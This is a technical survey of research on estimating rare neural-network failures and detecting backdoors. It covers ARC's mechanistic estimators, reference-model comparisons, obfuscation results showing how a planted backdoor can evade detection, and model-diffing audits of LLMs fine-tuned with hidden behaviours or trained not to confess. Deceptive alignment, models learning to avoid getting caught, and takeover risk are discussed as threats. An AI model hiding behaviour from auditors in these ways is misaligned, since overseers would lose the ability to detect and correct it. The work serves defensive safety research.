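| Tiny networks for algorithmic tasks | Gradient descent throughout | No general method |

#### Random half-spaces

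Suppose we pick k random directions in n-dimensional space and want to estimate the fraction of points that lie on the positive side of all of them. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs all zeros. Averaged over the choice of directions, the fraction is 2⁻ᵏ, because each direction is equally likely to put a given point on either side. To be more accurate than this average, an estimator has to use the particular directions it is given.

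ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time. After each, it replaces the exact function, which is 1 on the remaining region and 0 elsewhere, with the closest polynomial of degree d. After the last direction, it computes the average of the final polynomial exactly. In n dimensions, d is the largest degree for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². For example, in 100 dimensions, with computation equivalent to a million samples, d is 3. Fitting the polynomials by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. Writing them in terms of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian variables, reduces this to 1/ε² times a logarithmic factor.

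The same approach works for random logical formulas and for the permanents of random matrices of +1s and −1s. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from a lopsided Gaussian distribution or for directions that a learning algorithm had produced.

Hilton and colleagues have since looked for estimators that beat sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, so its sum over all sample sizes N is infinite. For some problems, they found mechanistic estimators for which this sum is finite. Besides random formulas, these problems include contractions of random tensors (sums of products of entries from random arrays) and the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. The result for linear operations holds in the worst case, so the operations don't have to be random, but they are much simpler than a neural network.

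#### Wide random networks

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues tracks the cumulants of each layer's activations. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how a distribution differs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order K.

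For networks of width n, the squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ. Reaching this rate required a correction for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these cumulants don't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the correction, the error stopped shrinking as width increased.

ARC tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The program is often slower than sampling in practice, because ARC didn't optimise it for real hardware.

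With the same number of samples (5,695), the method also beat every alternative the group tried on events rarer than the two-in-a-million example described earlier, down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They followed the gradient of the estimated error, without running either network on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

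#### The 2026 estimation challenge

On 28 May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the warm-up round of a public contest to improve on these results. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd scored entries on how accurately they estimated the average activation of each neuron in the last layer of a random network, with a bonus for using less computation.

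Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the entries, reports that several successful samplers replaced random inputs with 66,048 evenly spread ones, known as a Kerdock set. This lowers the expected squared error by about a third compared with randomly chosen pairs of opposite inputs. One participant proved that no other fixed set of that size, with non-negative weights on its points, could improve on the Kerdock set by more than 0.024% on the error measure used in the proof.

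A team called Puffi improved on ARC's method by compressing the fourth-order cumulants instead of calculating them in full. On 30 test networks, the squared error at layer 32 was 77% lower than with ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than with its fourth-order one. It was still about eight times higher than with the Kerdock set. Puffi's better-scoring entry used a mechanistic analysis of the first nine layers to correct a sampled estimate, which cut the error by about 18%.

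So sampling had the advantage on deep networks, even when the weights were random. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds the depth fixed and lets the width grow. ARC researchers argue that clever sampling can't keep this advantage forever. A sampler is itself a computation with random inputs, so the principle applies to it too, and some mechanistic estimator should match it. They admit that this argument has a gap, because it may need a different estimator for each sampler.

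#### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer keeps its random Gaussian weights, and gradient descent trains the second layer to match any target function. The algorithm E reads the full transcript of gradient descent and has to produce the explanation π in time proportional to the transcript's length.

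Tracking only low-order cumulants no longer works, because training can make the high-order ones the largest. ARC instead approximates the final neuron's input by a polynomial in the network's inputs. π consists of the polynomial's coefficients, with those of degree d stored in a d-dimensional array. If the hidden layer has more than 1/ε² neurons, π can hold all the arrays that G needs. ARC believes that E can learn them in parallel with gradient descent. This is plausible because the coefficients are sums over the hidden neurons, weighted by the trained weights, so each gradient step changes them in a simple way.

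G then calculates the cumulants of the final neuron's input from the arrays. Each cumulant is an infinite sum of products of array entries. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was looking for ways to recognise terms small enough to skip. In November 2025 ARC said it had made substantial partial progress on this, and thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. Seven months later, Winer said that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem with learned structure, which suggests that this problem was still open.

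#### Small networks trained throughout

Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. The next largest that ARC had studied hard had 432 weights, and ARC had failed to understand it fully.

### Compression as a form of explanation

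An explanation could be a shorter description of the weights. Suppose a network's million weights are 1,000 copies of one block of 1,000 random weights. An estimator that treats all million weights as independent will miss the correlations between the copies. If π contains the block and an instruction to copy it, G can analyse the copying directly and treat only the 1,000 weights in the block as random.

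Neyman turns this idea into a two-step plan:

1. Find an estimator that works, without any explanation, for every θ that has no efficient compression. An efficient compression is a much shorter program that rebuilds θ in time proportional to its length.
2. For any other θ, let π be an efficient compression that can't be compressed further. G checks that π rebuilds θ, then applies the first estimator to π.

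The first step relies on the hope that a method that works for random weights also works for all incompressible weights. If a hidden pattern in the weights made the estimate wrong, one could use that pattern to compress the weights.

The plan is easiest to state for an architecture that can run any program, such as a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly. A compressed program is still a program, so the same estimator can handle it. ARC therefore thinks an algorithm for random recurrent networks could be major progress towards the full principle. It also expects such an algorithm to be much harder to find than one for ordinary layered networks, because reusing weights lets complicated structure arise by chance.

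Neyman does not know whether E could find the compression in the time that T takes to find the weights. The Alignment Research Center has also found a flaw in the plan as stated. A network might begin by computing a one-way function of its weights and then use only the result. G would then need a compression of the result, and compressing the weights might not help. The unlucky network is also a problem, because knowing that T kept the best of a million settings narrows down the weights by only about 20 bits, and rebuilding them from that description would mean repeating the whole search.

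Winer prefers a related measure called sophistication, which counts only the length of the program needed to specify a set in which a string looks typical. A random string has no short description, but its sophistication is low because "it's random" covers everything important about it. For a network, the program would describe the distribution mentioned earlier, of which the weights are typical. Winer suggests that the full explanation might be a series of programs for producing the network, each longer and faster than the one before.

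### Can anyone find the explanations?

Matolcsi's doubts start with mathematics. ARC's programme rests on a "no-coincidence principle", which says that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Mathematicians have a simple informal argument for many statements they can't prove, such as the existence of infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. But the group found no such argument for the Hadamard conjecture, a short statement about matrices of +1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true. Matolcsi adds that nobody has ever created a formal language for informal arguments, although mathematicians have long used them.

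A search for explanations could also run out of time before it reaches the dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned Newton's theory of gravity, which explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its time deriving that theory. The group's 2026 answer, described earlier, is that π should cover all the structure that training put into the network.

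The remaining facts are about the outside world, and no analysis of the weights can explain them. Matolcsi worried that "the model behaves well when asked" could be accepted as such a fact, as "Obama" following "Barack" would be. The commenter who had returned to the centre replied in 2026 that the method should prefer simple facts. The link between the two names takes only a few parameters to store, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning algorithm would not adopt it as a basic fact about the data. This reply depends on a learning method that reliably prefers simpler facts, and the group has not yet tested one.

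Matolcsi also asked how explanations should treat other agents. We expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, and we rarely need to know more. This kind of explanation is dangerous when an AI system builds another to do its work, because a competent system might reach its goal by unacceptable means. The commenter agreed, and said that ARC's methods would not guarantee that systems built by an aligned system are aligned.

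Another difficulty is that E has to follow training from the first step, but a company might only fine-tune a model it trained years ago. Matolcsi thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to retrain from scratch.

One of the centre's researchers defended a narrower goal, a theory of informal arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. After further discussion, the researcher accepted that any realistic use would still have to deal with facts learned from data.

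Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0% and left ARC, but reported that people there usually said 10–20%. Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

Christiano argues that this work is worth doing, though unlikely to succeed, because existing alignment and control methods may break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of that at 20–30%. Training penalises bad behaviour that developers can see, so it may produce models that only learn to avoid getting caught. If such a model behaves identically to a good one in training, a penalty based on behaviour can't distinguish them, but a mechanistic estimate could, because it would also cover how each would behave elsewhere. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over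 the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers exceptional for a single project.

He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but is much less sure that finding them is practical. The main evidence that it is practical comes from the history of mathematics, where people discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and could reliably explain them by hand too. If gradient descent discovers the patterns in a network, perhaps it can also find the explanations. But patterns that people noticed unaided may be unusually easy to explain, so the comparison may be too optimistic.

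Christiano also values the programme because it makes testable claims. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Explaining the networks in Hilton's collection would be a huge milestone. A harder test would be to explain the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to judge positions. The first step would be to estimate White's chance of winning from a given position if both sides move at random, more accurately than by playing out sample games. The next would be to explain why the network's scores correlate with the results of such random games. Christiano says this might be about halfway to explaining a language model.

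## Giving the estimator a clean model to compare with

A developer who has no explanation of a network may still have a second network to compare it with. A clean reference model is one that the developer assumes to lack the failure in question. Let θ₀ be its weights, and let d be the probability that the two networks give different outputs on an input drawn from D. The suspect network can fail only where the reference fails too or where the two differ, so

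p(θ) ≤ p(θ₀) + d.

If the reference never fails, d is an upper bound on the failure probability, and measuring d doesn't require a catastrophe detector. But estimating d by sampling takes at least as much compute as estimating p(θ). The bound is also loose when the networks differ for harmless reasons, which is common. A developer with a trustworthy reference as good as the suspect network would deploy the reference instead.

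### Where a reference can come from

| Reference | What the developer assumes | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before a suspect change, such as fine-tuning | The failure arrived with the change | A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data |
| A second run of T on z with an honest seed | The old seed caused the failure | Anything that T or z produces under most seeds |
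| A weaker model that the developer trusts | The weaker model lacks the failure and is good enough to compare | Harm that the weaker model can't recognise |
| A model distilled from the suspect, meaning trained to imitate its outputs | The imitated outputs don't carry the failure, and training doesn't recreate it | A failure that slightly affects ordinary outputs |

An earlier version of the model is usually the easiest reference to get, because developers tend to keep it. A second training run takes as much compute as the first, and two clean runs also differ from each other. If two classifiers are each 95% accurate, they can disagree on up to 10% of inputs without either having a backdoor. A weaker model will disagree with the suspect model even more often, mostly because of its own errors.

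### With an input and without one

Running both networks on an input immediately shows whether they differ on it, however well someone has hidden the difference. For example, whenever the signature backdoor changes the decision on an altered loan application, the backdoored classifier and the clean one give opposite answers.

An estimator has to account for inputs that nobody has supplied yet, and even a perfect reference model may not help with those. The argument below is theoretical and makes two standard assumptions, that secure pseudorandom generators and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

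Let f be a public, clean classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer for each k-bit input. Let g be a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to 2k, as in the preimage example. For any 2k-bit string y, let f_y(x) be the opposite of f(x) if g(x) = y, and f(x) otherwise. The estimator receives f and an obfuscated version of f_y.

1. If y is random, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ no input satisfies g(x) = y, and f_y behaves exactly like f. Once we pad f to the same size, no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated f_y from an obfuscated copy of f.
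2. If y = g(x\*) for a random x\*, then f_y differs from f at x\*. An efficient test that could distinguish this obfuscated program from one with a random y would break g, as in the preimage example, because anyone can build and obfuscate f_y for any string y.
3. Putting these together, no efficient test can distinguish an obfuscated copy of f from a program that disagrees with f at x\*. The test may use f freely, because f is public and doesn't depend on y.

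No efficient search can find a disagreement either, because anyone who found one could confirm it by running both programs and would then know that the suspect was not a copy of f. If f never fails and every reversed answer counts as a failure, p(θ) is zero for the copy and at least 2⁻ᵏ for the planted program, yet an efficient estimator must behave almost identically on both. As before, trying every input is possible when k is as small as 30.

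Without obfuscation, someone reading the weights could see that the network compares g(x) with y, but couldn't tell whether any input would match. Obfuscation hides the comparison as well. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a closely related result for a program that also checks a digital signature before it changes its answer.

### Making a reference out of the suspect model

A buyer who has only the suspect network could try to reconstruct the clean one from it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, uses a backdoor game to show when this is possible. The defender receives either a clean function f with a random input or a backdoored function f\* with its random trigger x\*, and must decide which pair it received. Both functions come from the same class of yes-or-no functions and differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.

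The defender can read the function it receives and run it on samples from D, but it never gets f as a reference for f\*. If it did, it could win by comparing their outputs on the given input.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, how often it can win depends on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15vε, and the attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (v − 1)ε/2, or to 1/2 if that is larger. Defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1/v.

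The defender wins by distilling the suspect many times and taking a vote. With v equal to a million and ε equal to one in a billion, the method would go like this:

1. Draw about 200 million inputs from D and label them with the suspect's answers. The chance that any of these answers differs from the clean function's is at most about 20%.
2. Use the sample to predict the clean function's answer on the given input. With correct labels, the best available method is wrong on at most 0.5% of random inputs.
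3. Repeat this 2,000 times with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect's answer, report the input as a trigger.

The defender then loses at most about 1.5% of the time. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose x\* might pick an input on which the predictions are usually wrong.

ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, a disagreement rate of one in a billion could therefore be high enough for the attacker to prevent the defender from doing better than chance. Restoring a 1.5% bound would require a rate of one in a trillion. These figures assume the worst choice of f and D, and learning often works much better in practice than such bounds suggest.

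ARC also gives a reason to expect ε to be small in deceptive alignment. If the deceptive model differed from the intended one at a rate much higher than 1/v, the difference would show up repeatedly during training, and training would remove it. This argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

#### When the defender has limited time

The prediction method behind the general theorem takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a faster version works for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples, if ε is small enough. The faster version fails for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

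Their counterexample is the punctured pseudorandom function described earlier, where f\* stores a wrong answer for x\* and agrees with f everywhere else. The proof uses an intermediate program that has the punctured key but stores the correct answer. This program behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable. Changing the stored answer is also undetectable, because the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

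This complements the result for f_y, where the estimator has the clean function but no trigger. Here, the defender knows the trigger and lacks the clean function. Either can be useless alone, but someone with both can expose the backdoor in one comparison.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a way to regularise the suspect without retraining it. The defender draws a random function from the suspect's neighbourhood, favouring functions that agree with the suspect on more inputs, and checks whether the drawn function and the suspect give the same answer on the given input. Two functions that rarely disagree have almost the same neighbourhood, so a backdoor hardly affects the draw. This method needs only one draw, and its guarantee is weaker by just a logarithmic factor. Adding random noise to the suspect's weights could approximate the draw, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

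#### Decision trees

Decision trees are an easy case. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, the probability of reaching a particular leaf after reading k different bits is 2⁻ᵏ.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win at least 99% of the time. The defender counts the different bits that the tree checks on the given input and reports a trigger if there are 17 or more. In a clean tree, a random input has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching each leaf that deep, so its chance of reaching any of them is below 1%.

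If x\* reached shallow leaves in both the clean and the backdoored tree, the two trees would give different answers on every input that reaches the same two leaves. That would be too many inputs if ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. It is probably the backdoored tree's leaf, because x\* is random and so is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the clean tree. Checking the leaf's depth takes a single run of the tree and needs no reference model.

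Estimation is just as easy here. Adding up 2⁻ᵏ over the leaves that give a failing output gives the exact failure probability, however small.

A similar check for rare internal events can fail for other kinds of programs. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple clean one on a single input, even though each of its gates receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. In a more direct version of the formula, one part is true for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. A defender would have to rewrite the formula to see the rare event.

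### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for producing a clean model from a suspect one without checking whether the suspect model has a backdoor. The method relies on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

For example, suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. We can compute x + y by picking a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then using it again to add the results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The program is given the original sum only by chance, so a fault in that particular sum has almost no effect.

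In their definition, a secure method must output an accurate model from nearly the same distribution whichever suspect it starts from. The defender chooses this "canonical" distribution without reference to the suspect, and it could be, for example, the distribution of models from an honest training run. The suspect must be accurate on average, which the defender can test. The defender must also assume that the correct answers have a suitable structure.

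#### Linear and polynomial answers

Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, and the inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region. To estimate the answer at x\*, the method picks two random points on a line through x\*, runs the suspect model on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x\*. It repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each of the two points is uniformly distributed on its own, even if an attacker chose x\*, so the suspect model is probably accurate at both.

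The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But the guaranteed error is 20n times the suspect's usual error. With 100 input numbers and a suspect that is usually accurate to 0.001, the answer is only guaranteed to be within 2 of the correct value. In many dimensions, random points tend to be far from x\* and at nearly the same distance from it, so extending the line magnifies small errors.

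If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a refined version multiplies the error by about n⁰·⁹ and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer. For polynomials of degree k, the error can grow by a factor of roughly (nk²)ᵏ.

#### Answers that a few parities describe

A third method applies to functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities. The method assumes the correct answers are close to a function with no small nonzero weights. It queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from clean labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker has almost no influence on the final model.

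Decision trees of depth at most log₂ n meet this condition. The method takes polynomial time for them, while the known way to learn them from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps. But the theorem applies only if the suspect model is extremely accurate. For 1,024-bit inputs, the model can be wrong on only about 2.7 in 100 million. Confirming that by sampling would take more than 100 million labelled examples, even if the model got them all right.

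When this third method works, it also makes estimation easier. Even an unlimited test could barely distinguish between the cleaned model and a random draw from the canonical distribution, so an estimator that is reliable on that distribution is almost as reliable on the cleaned model, whatever the attacker did. The estimate would apply to the cleaned model, which is the one to deploy, and not to the suspect model.

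Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that if the correct answers have no structure, removing a backdoor is no easier than learning from scratch, at least for methods that only query the suspect model. Their theorems don't yet apply to an AI assistant, because nobody knows a linear function or short list of parities that gives good answers to engineering requests.

### Comparing language models before and after fine-tuning

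Experiments with language models mostly use the first kind of reference, the same model before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The team had fine-tuned 20 of them to believe false facts, and other researchers had given the rest different quirks, such as offering bad medical advice or hiding a secret word.

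Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over the first five tokens. They then converted this average difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect. An AI agent used the results to infer what the fine-tuning was for.

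| What the agent had | Found the general purpose | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

The agent in the last row also had a clean reference model but could compare only outputs. Examining the networks' internals helped much more than asking ten times as many questions.

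The traces were probably so clear because the fine-tuning data was narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the threshold for identifying the general purpose. Fine-tuning a model for general conversation left little or no trace. A developer's real training data is much more like the data in these harder cases.

Other comparisons have had similar success with deliberately altered models:

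- Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, learn a shared dictionary of internal features for the two models, with extra weight on features that changed. In 10 altered models, they found features that caused the new behaviour.
- *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give each possible next token. The differences indicate what fine-tuning taught, even on unrelated text.
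- *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a simpler method based on a language model finds differences about as well as one based on internal features.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. One method keeps only the main direction in which fine-tuning changed each weight matrix. It worked well on models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but was little better than the baseline on models that learned it from example conversations. A second method, which exaggerates differences in token scores, worked even without the original model, using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference instead.

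A reference can also come from another developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the shared-dictionary method to models with different architectures. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the reference as a control. Fine-tuning 3–25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour separated models that already had the behaviour from matched models that didn't. Fine-tuning too many parameters made the two groups look alike.

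#### Making rare behaviour more common

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) is closest to the problem of rare failures. It generates text from exaggerated token scores:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before).

With α = 1, the effect of fine-tuning on each score doubles.

| Change to the model | Bad outputs normally | Bad outputs with amplification |
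|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A backdoor, with the trigger absent | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| The first 5% of a reinforcement learning run | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

In the last case, the model was giving the harmful reply about once in 100 attempts by the end of the run, so amplification had given an early warning. The first and last rows each describe replies to a single prompt.

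Goodfire stresses that the method makes bad behaviour easier to find but doesn't measure how often it occurs. An amplified model could still help with measurement by supplying samples for importance sampling, like the unsafe model variants that Angell and colleagues use.

The model in the backdoor experiment was trained to repeat a hateful phrase only after the trigger. The experiment worked because the phrase also became slightly more likely without the trigger. But the obfuscated f_y agrees exactly with f on every input except x\*, so there is no difference to amplify on any other input. Comparing internal activations wouldn't help an efficient estimator either, because it couldn't distinguish the activations of a planted program from those of an obfuscated copy of f.

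### Does the reference share the failure?

A reference model does not help against a failure it shares, which is one reason ARC doubts that distillation would work against deceptive alignment. Other ways of regularising the suspect model may not help either, because many of them might also favour deceptive models.

The more often the two models fail in the same way, the fewer failures the comparison catches. Suppose the suspect model fails on one input in a million, and the developer blocks any output on which the models disagree. If the reference model gives the same bad output on 10% of those failing inputs, failures get through on one input in 10 million. If it does so on all of them, the comparison catches no failures.

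If the training data is poisoned, a second model trained on it will probably have the same backdoor, because the same poison can plant the backdoor under most honestly chosen seeds. To get a clean model, the developer would have to remove the poison from the data before retraining, or use a model trained on different data.

A second run is much more useful when the seed has been tampered with. In the random Fourier features backdoor, adding the secret key ω to an input reverses the suspect network's answer, but should change an honestly trained network's answer only about half the time. Comparing the suspect with one honest reference would therefore miss the reversal about half the time. Ten honest references would usually disagree with one another on the altered input while mostly agreeing on ordinary ones, and that disagreement would be a warning.

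Distillation can also pass on a failure even when every imitated output looks harmless. One model that Minder and colleagues studied had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an example of subliminal learning. The theorem about distilling and voting doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the clean and suspect functions give identical answers on almost every input. But two language models can differ slightly in their token probabilities on every input, and a student model can learn from those differences.

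There is less evidence about deceptive alignment. A second deceptive model might misbehave in response to the same signs that training is over, as ARC fears, but it might also misbehave at different times or in different ways. None of the experiments above measures how often independently trained models share a rare failure.

An earlier checkpoint from the same run avoids some of this problem. A network with random initial weights hasn't learned to deceive, so if the final network is deceptive, it became so during training. A developer with the training transcript can compare successive checkpoints to look for when this happened, as Goodfire did on a small scale with reinforcement learning. But the checkpoints from before the change may be too weak to serve as references for the finished model, and nearly every step of training also changes the network in ways the developer wants.

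## When a restricted guarantee says nothing

A true guarantee is vacuous if an estimator could meet it without learning anything about the failures of concern. Restricting a guarantee to a known training process can make it achievable, but it can also make it vacuous, and readers can't always tell which from the wording.

Software verification has the same problem. A model checker tests whether a design meets a specification in every possible run. The specification "every request gets a reply" holds for a design in which no request can arrive. According to *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, most tools offer no supporting evidence when a specification holds, so a mistake in the specification or the model can look like success. The usual remedy, which Purandare and Somenzi describe in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, is to look for specifications that would still hold if they were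 stricter.

We can check the statement "the estimator G is accurate on every network in this class" in a similar way, by replacing G with a constant or replacing "G is accurate" with "the network never fails". If the new statement is also true, we learn nothing about G from the original.

### Always answering zero

If a network's failure probability is p, always answering zero has a squared error of p², while sampling n inputs has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Answering zero is at least as accurate when p² ≤ p(1 − p)/n, which simplifies to n ≤ 1/p − 1. For p = 10⁻⁹, sampling is therefore no more accurate than answering zero until n reaches a billion.

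| Runs of the network | Typical error of sampling | Error of always answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |

With a million runs, sampling also returns zero 99.9% of the time. Its error comes from the other 0.1%, when the sample includes a failure and the estimate is at least a thousand times too high.

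The train-and-explain conjecture isn't strictly vacuous, because it has to hold for every tolerance ε, and always answering zero violates it once 1/ε² exceeds 1/p. But for a developer limited to a million runs, always answering zero already meets the guarantee if p is below one in a million. The Alignment Research Center also gives a version without ε, in which the squared error must be no larger than the variance of a single run. Always answering zero meets that whenever p is at most 1/2. This version rules out that answer only because the "network" may be a bundle of m copies whose outputs are averaged, so m plays the role of the number of samples.

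Part of the trouble is that squared error can be tiny even when an estimate is wrong by many orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* gives the example of a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. The squared error is about 10⁻²⁰, while the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, is about 206. But bounding relative error is too strict a requirement for arbitrary weights, since no efficient estimator can keep that error below 100% unless P = NP.

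Plain sampling is also a weak baseline. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples when they could sample from an unsafe variant of the model. If the same reduction held at p = 10⁻⁹, their method would become more accurate than an estimate of zero after about 50 to 100 million runs, compared with a billion for plain sampling. It would still return zero for a failure that can't be found with any variant of the model.

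The Alignment Research Center replies that performing as well as sampling is only a minimum, and that the same estimator should do far better on trained networks because they have so much structure. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano states the larger ambition, which includes answering questions that sampling could never settle but that should be easy for anyone who understood how the model works.

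That reply is a prediction. To support it, someone would have to take trained networks with known failure rates well below 1/n, give the estimator as much computation as n runs, and show that its typical error is well under 100% of the true rate. The failures should be ones that training produced, because an example built from three independent conditions shows only that structure can help when someone has put it there.

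Wu and colleagues have the right kind of evidence, but only for random, untrained networks. They sorted failure probabilities from 205 random seeds into seven bands, each covering a factor of ten, and reported the error in each band relative to the probabilities in it. An estimator that always returns zero has an error of exactly 100% in every band on that measure, so it can't produce an error below 30%.

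There is much less evidence for trained networks. Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the best constant guess on small trained transformers, at probabilities too low to estimate by sampling. However, it assumes that activations outside its sample resemble those in it, which the Alignment Research Center's rule for mechanistic methods forbids. The result is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that a network's internals are useful for estimating rare events, but it doesn't test the principle. The Alignment Research Center wrote in its contest announcement that good white-box estimation for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models". Christiano's own example is more discouraging. One can generate simple maths problems at random and measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing the model, even though solving them is a common event.

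### One bad run in a million

Averaging over seeds can hide a dangerous network in the same way that averaging over inputs hides a rare failure.

Suppose one training run in a million produces a network that fails on one input in a thousand, and all other runs produce networks that never fail. An estimator that always gives a failure rate of zero is right for the networks that never fail and off by 10⁻³ for the rest. Its mean squared error over training runs is 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻³)² = 10⁻¹².

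A developer deploys one run, not the average. At a million queries a day, a bad network would fail about a thousand times daily. The developer has a one-in-a-million chance of getting such a network, and the estimate gives no warning if it does. Several kinds of guarantee look very different when we apply them to this one estimator:

| What the guarantee limits | Value when G always answers zero |
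|---|---|
| Mean squared error over seeds | 10⁻¹² |
| Failures missed per input, averaged over seeds | 10⁻⁹ |
| Share of all networks on which G is wrong | One in a million |
| Share of dangerous networks that G misses | 100% |

The average number of missed failures is the right figure for an insurer covering millions of independently trained models. For a single model, it combines two possibilities, that the model never fails and that it fails every minute or two.

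A guarantee that holds with high probability is better only if the permitted share η of failures is smaller than the share of bad runs, which nobody knows in advance. A developer who trains 100 models and deploys the one with the best test scores can also raise the chance of a bad network by up to a factor of 100, to one in 10,000, if bad networks score well.

The comparison with sampling gives only limited protection. The mean of p(1 − p) over seeds is about 10⁻⁹, so the bound on mean squared error for n runs is 10⁻⁹/n, and an estimator that always returns zero exceeds it once n passes about 1,000. But if the ordinary networks fail on one input in a million instead of never, an estimator that always returns one in a million meets the bound up to about a million runs, although 5,000 samples from a bad network would include about five failures. Sampling's small errors on the ordinary networks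 raise the allowed average error enough to permit a large error on the rare bad one.

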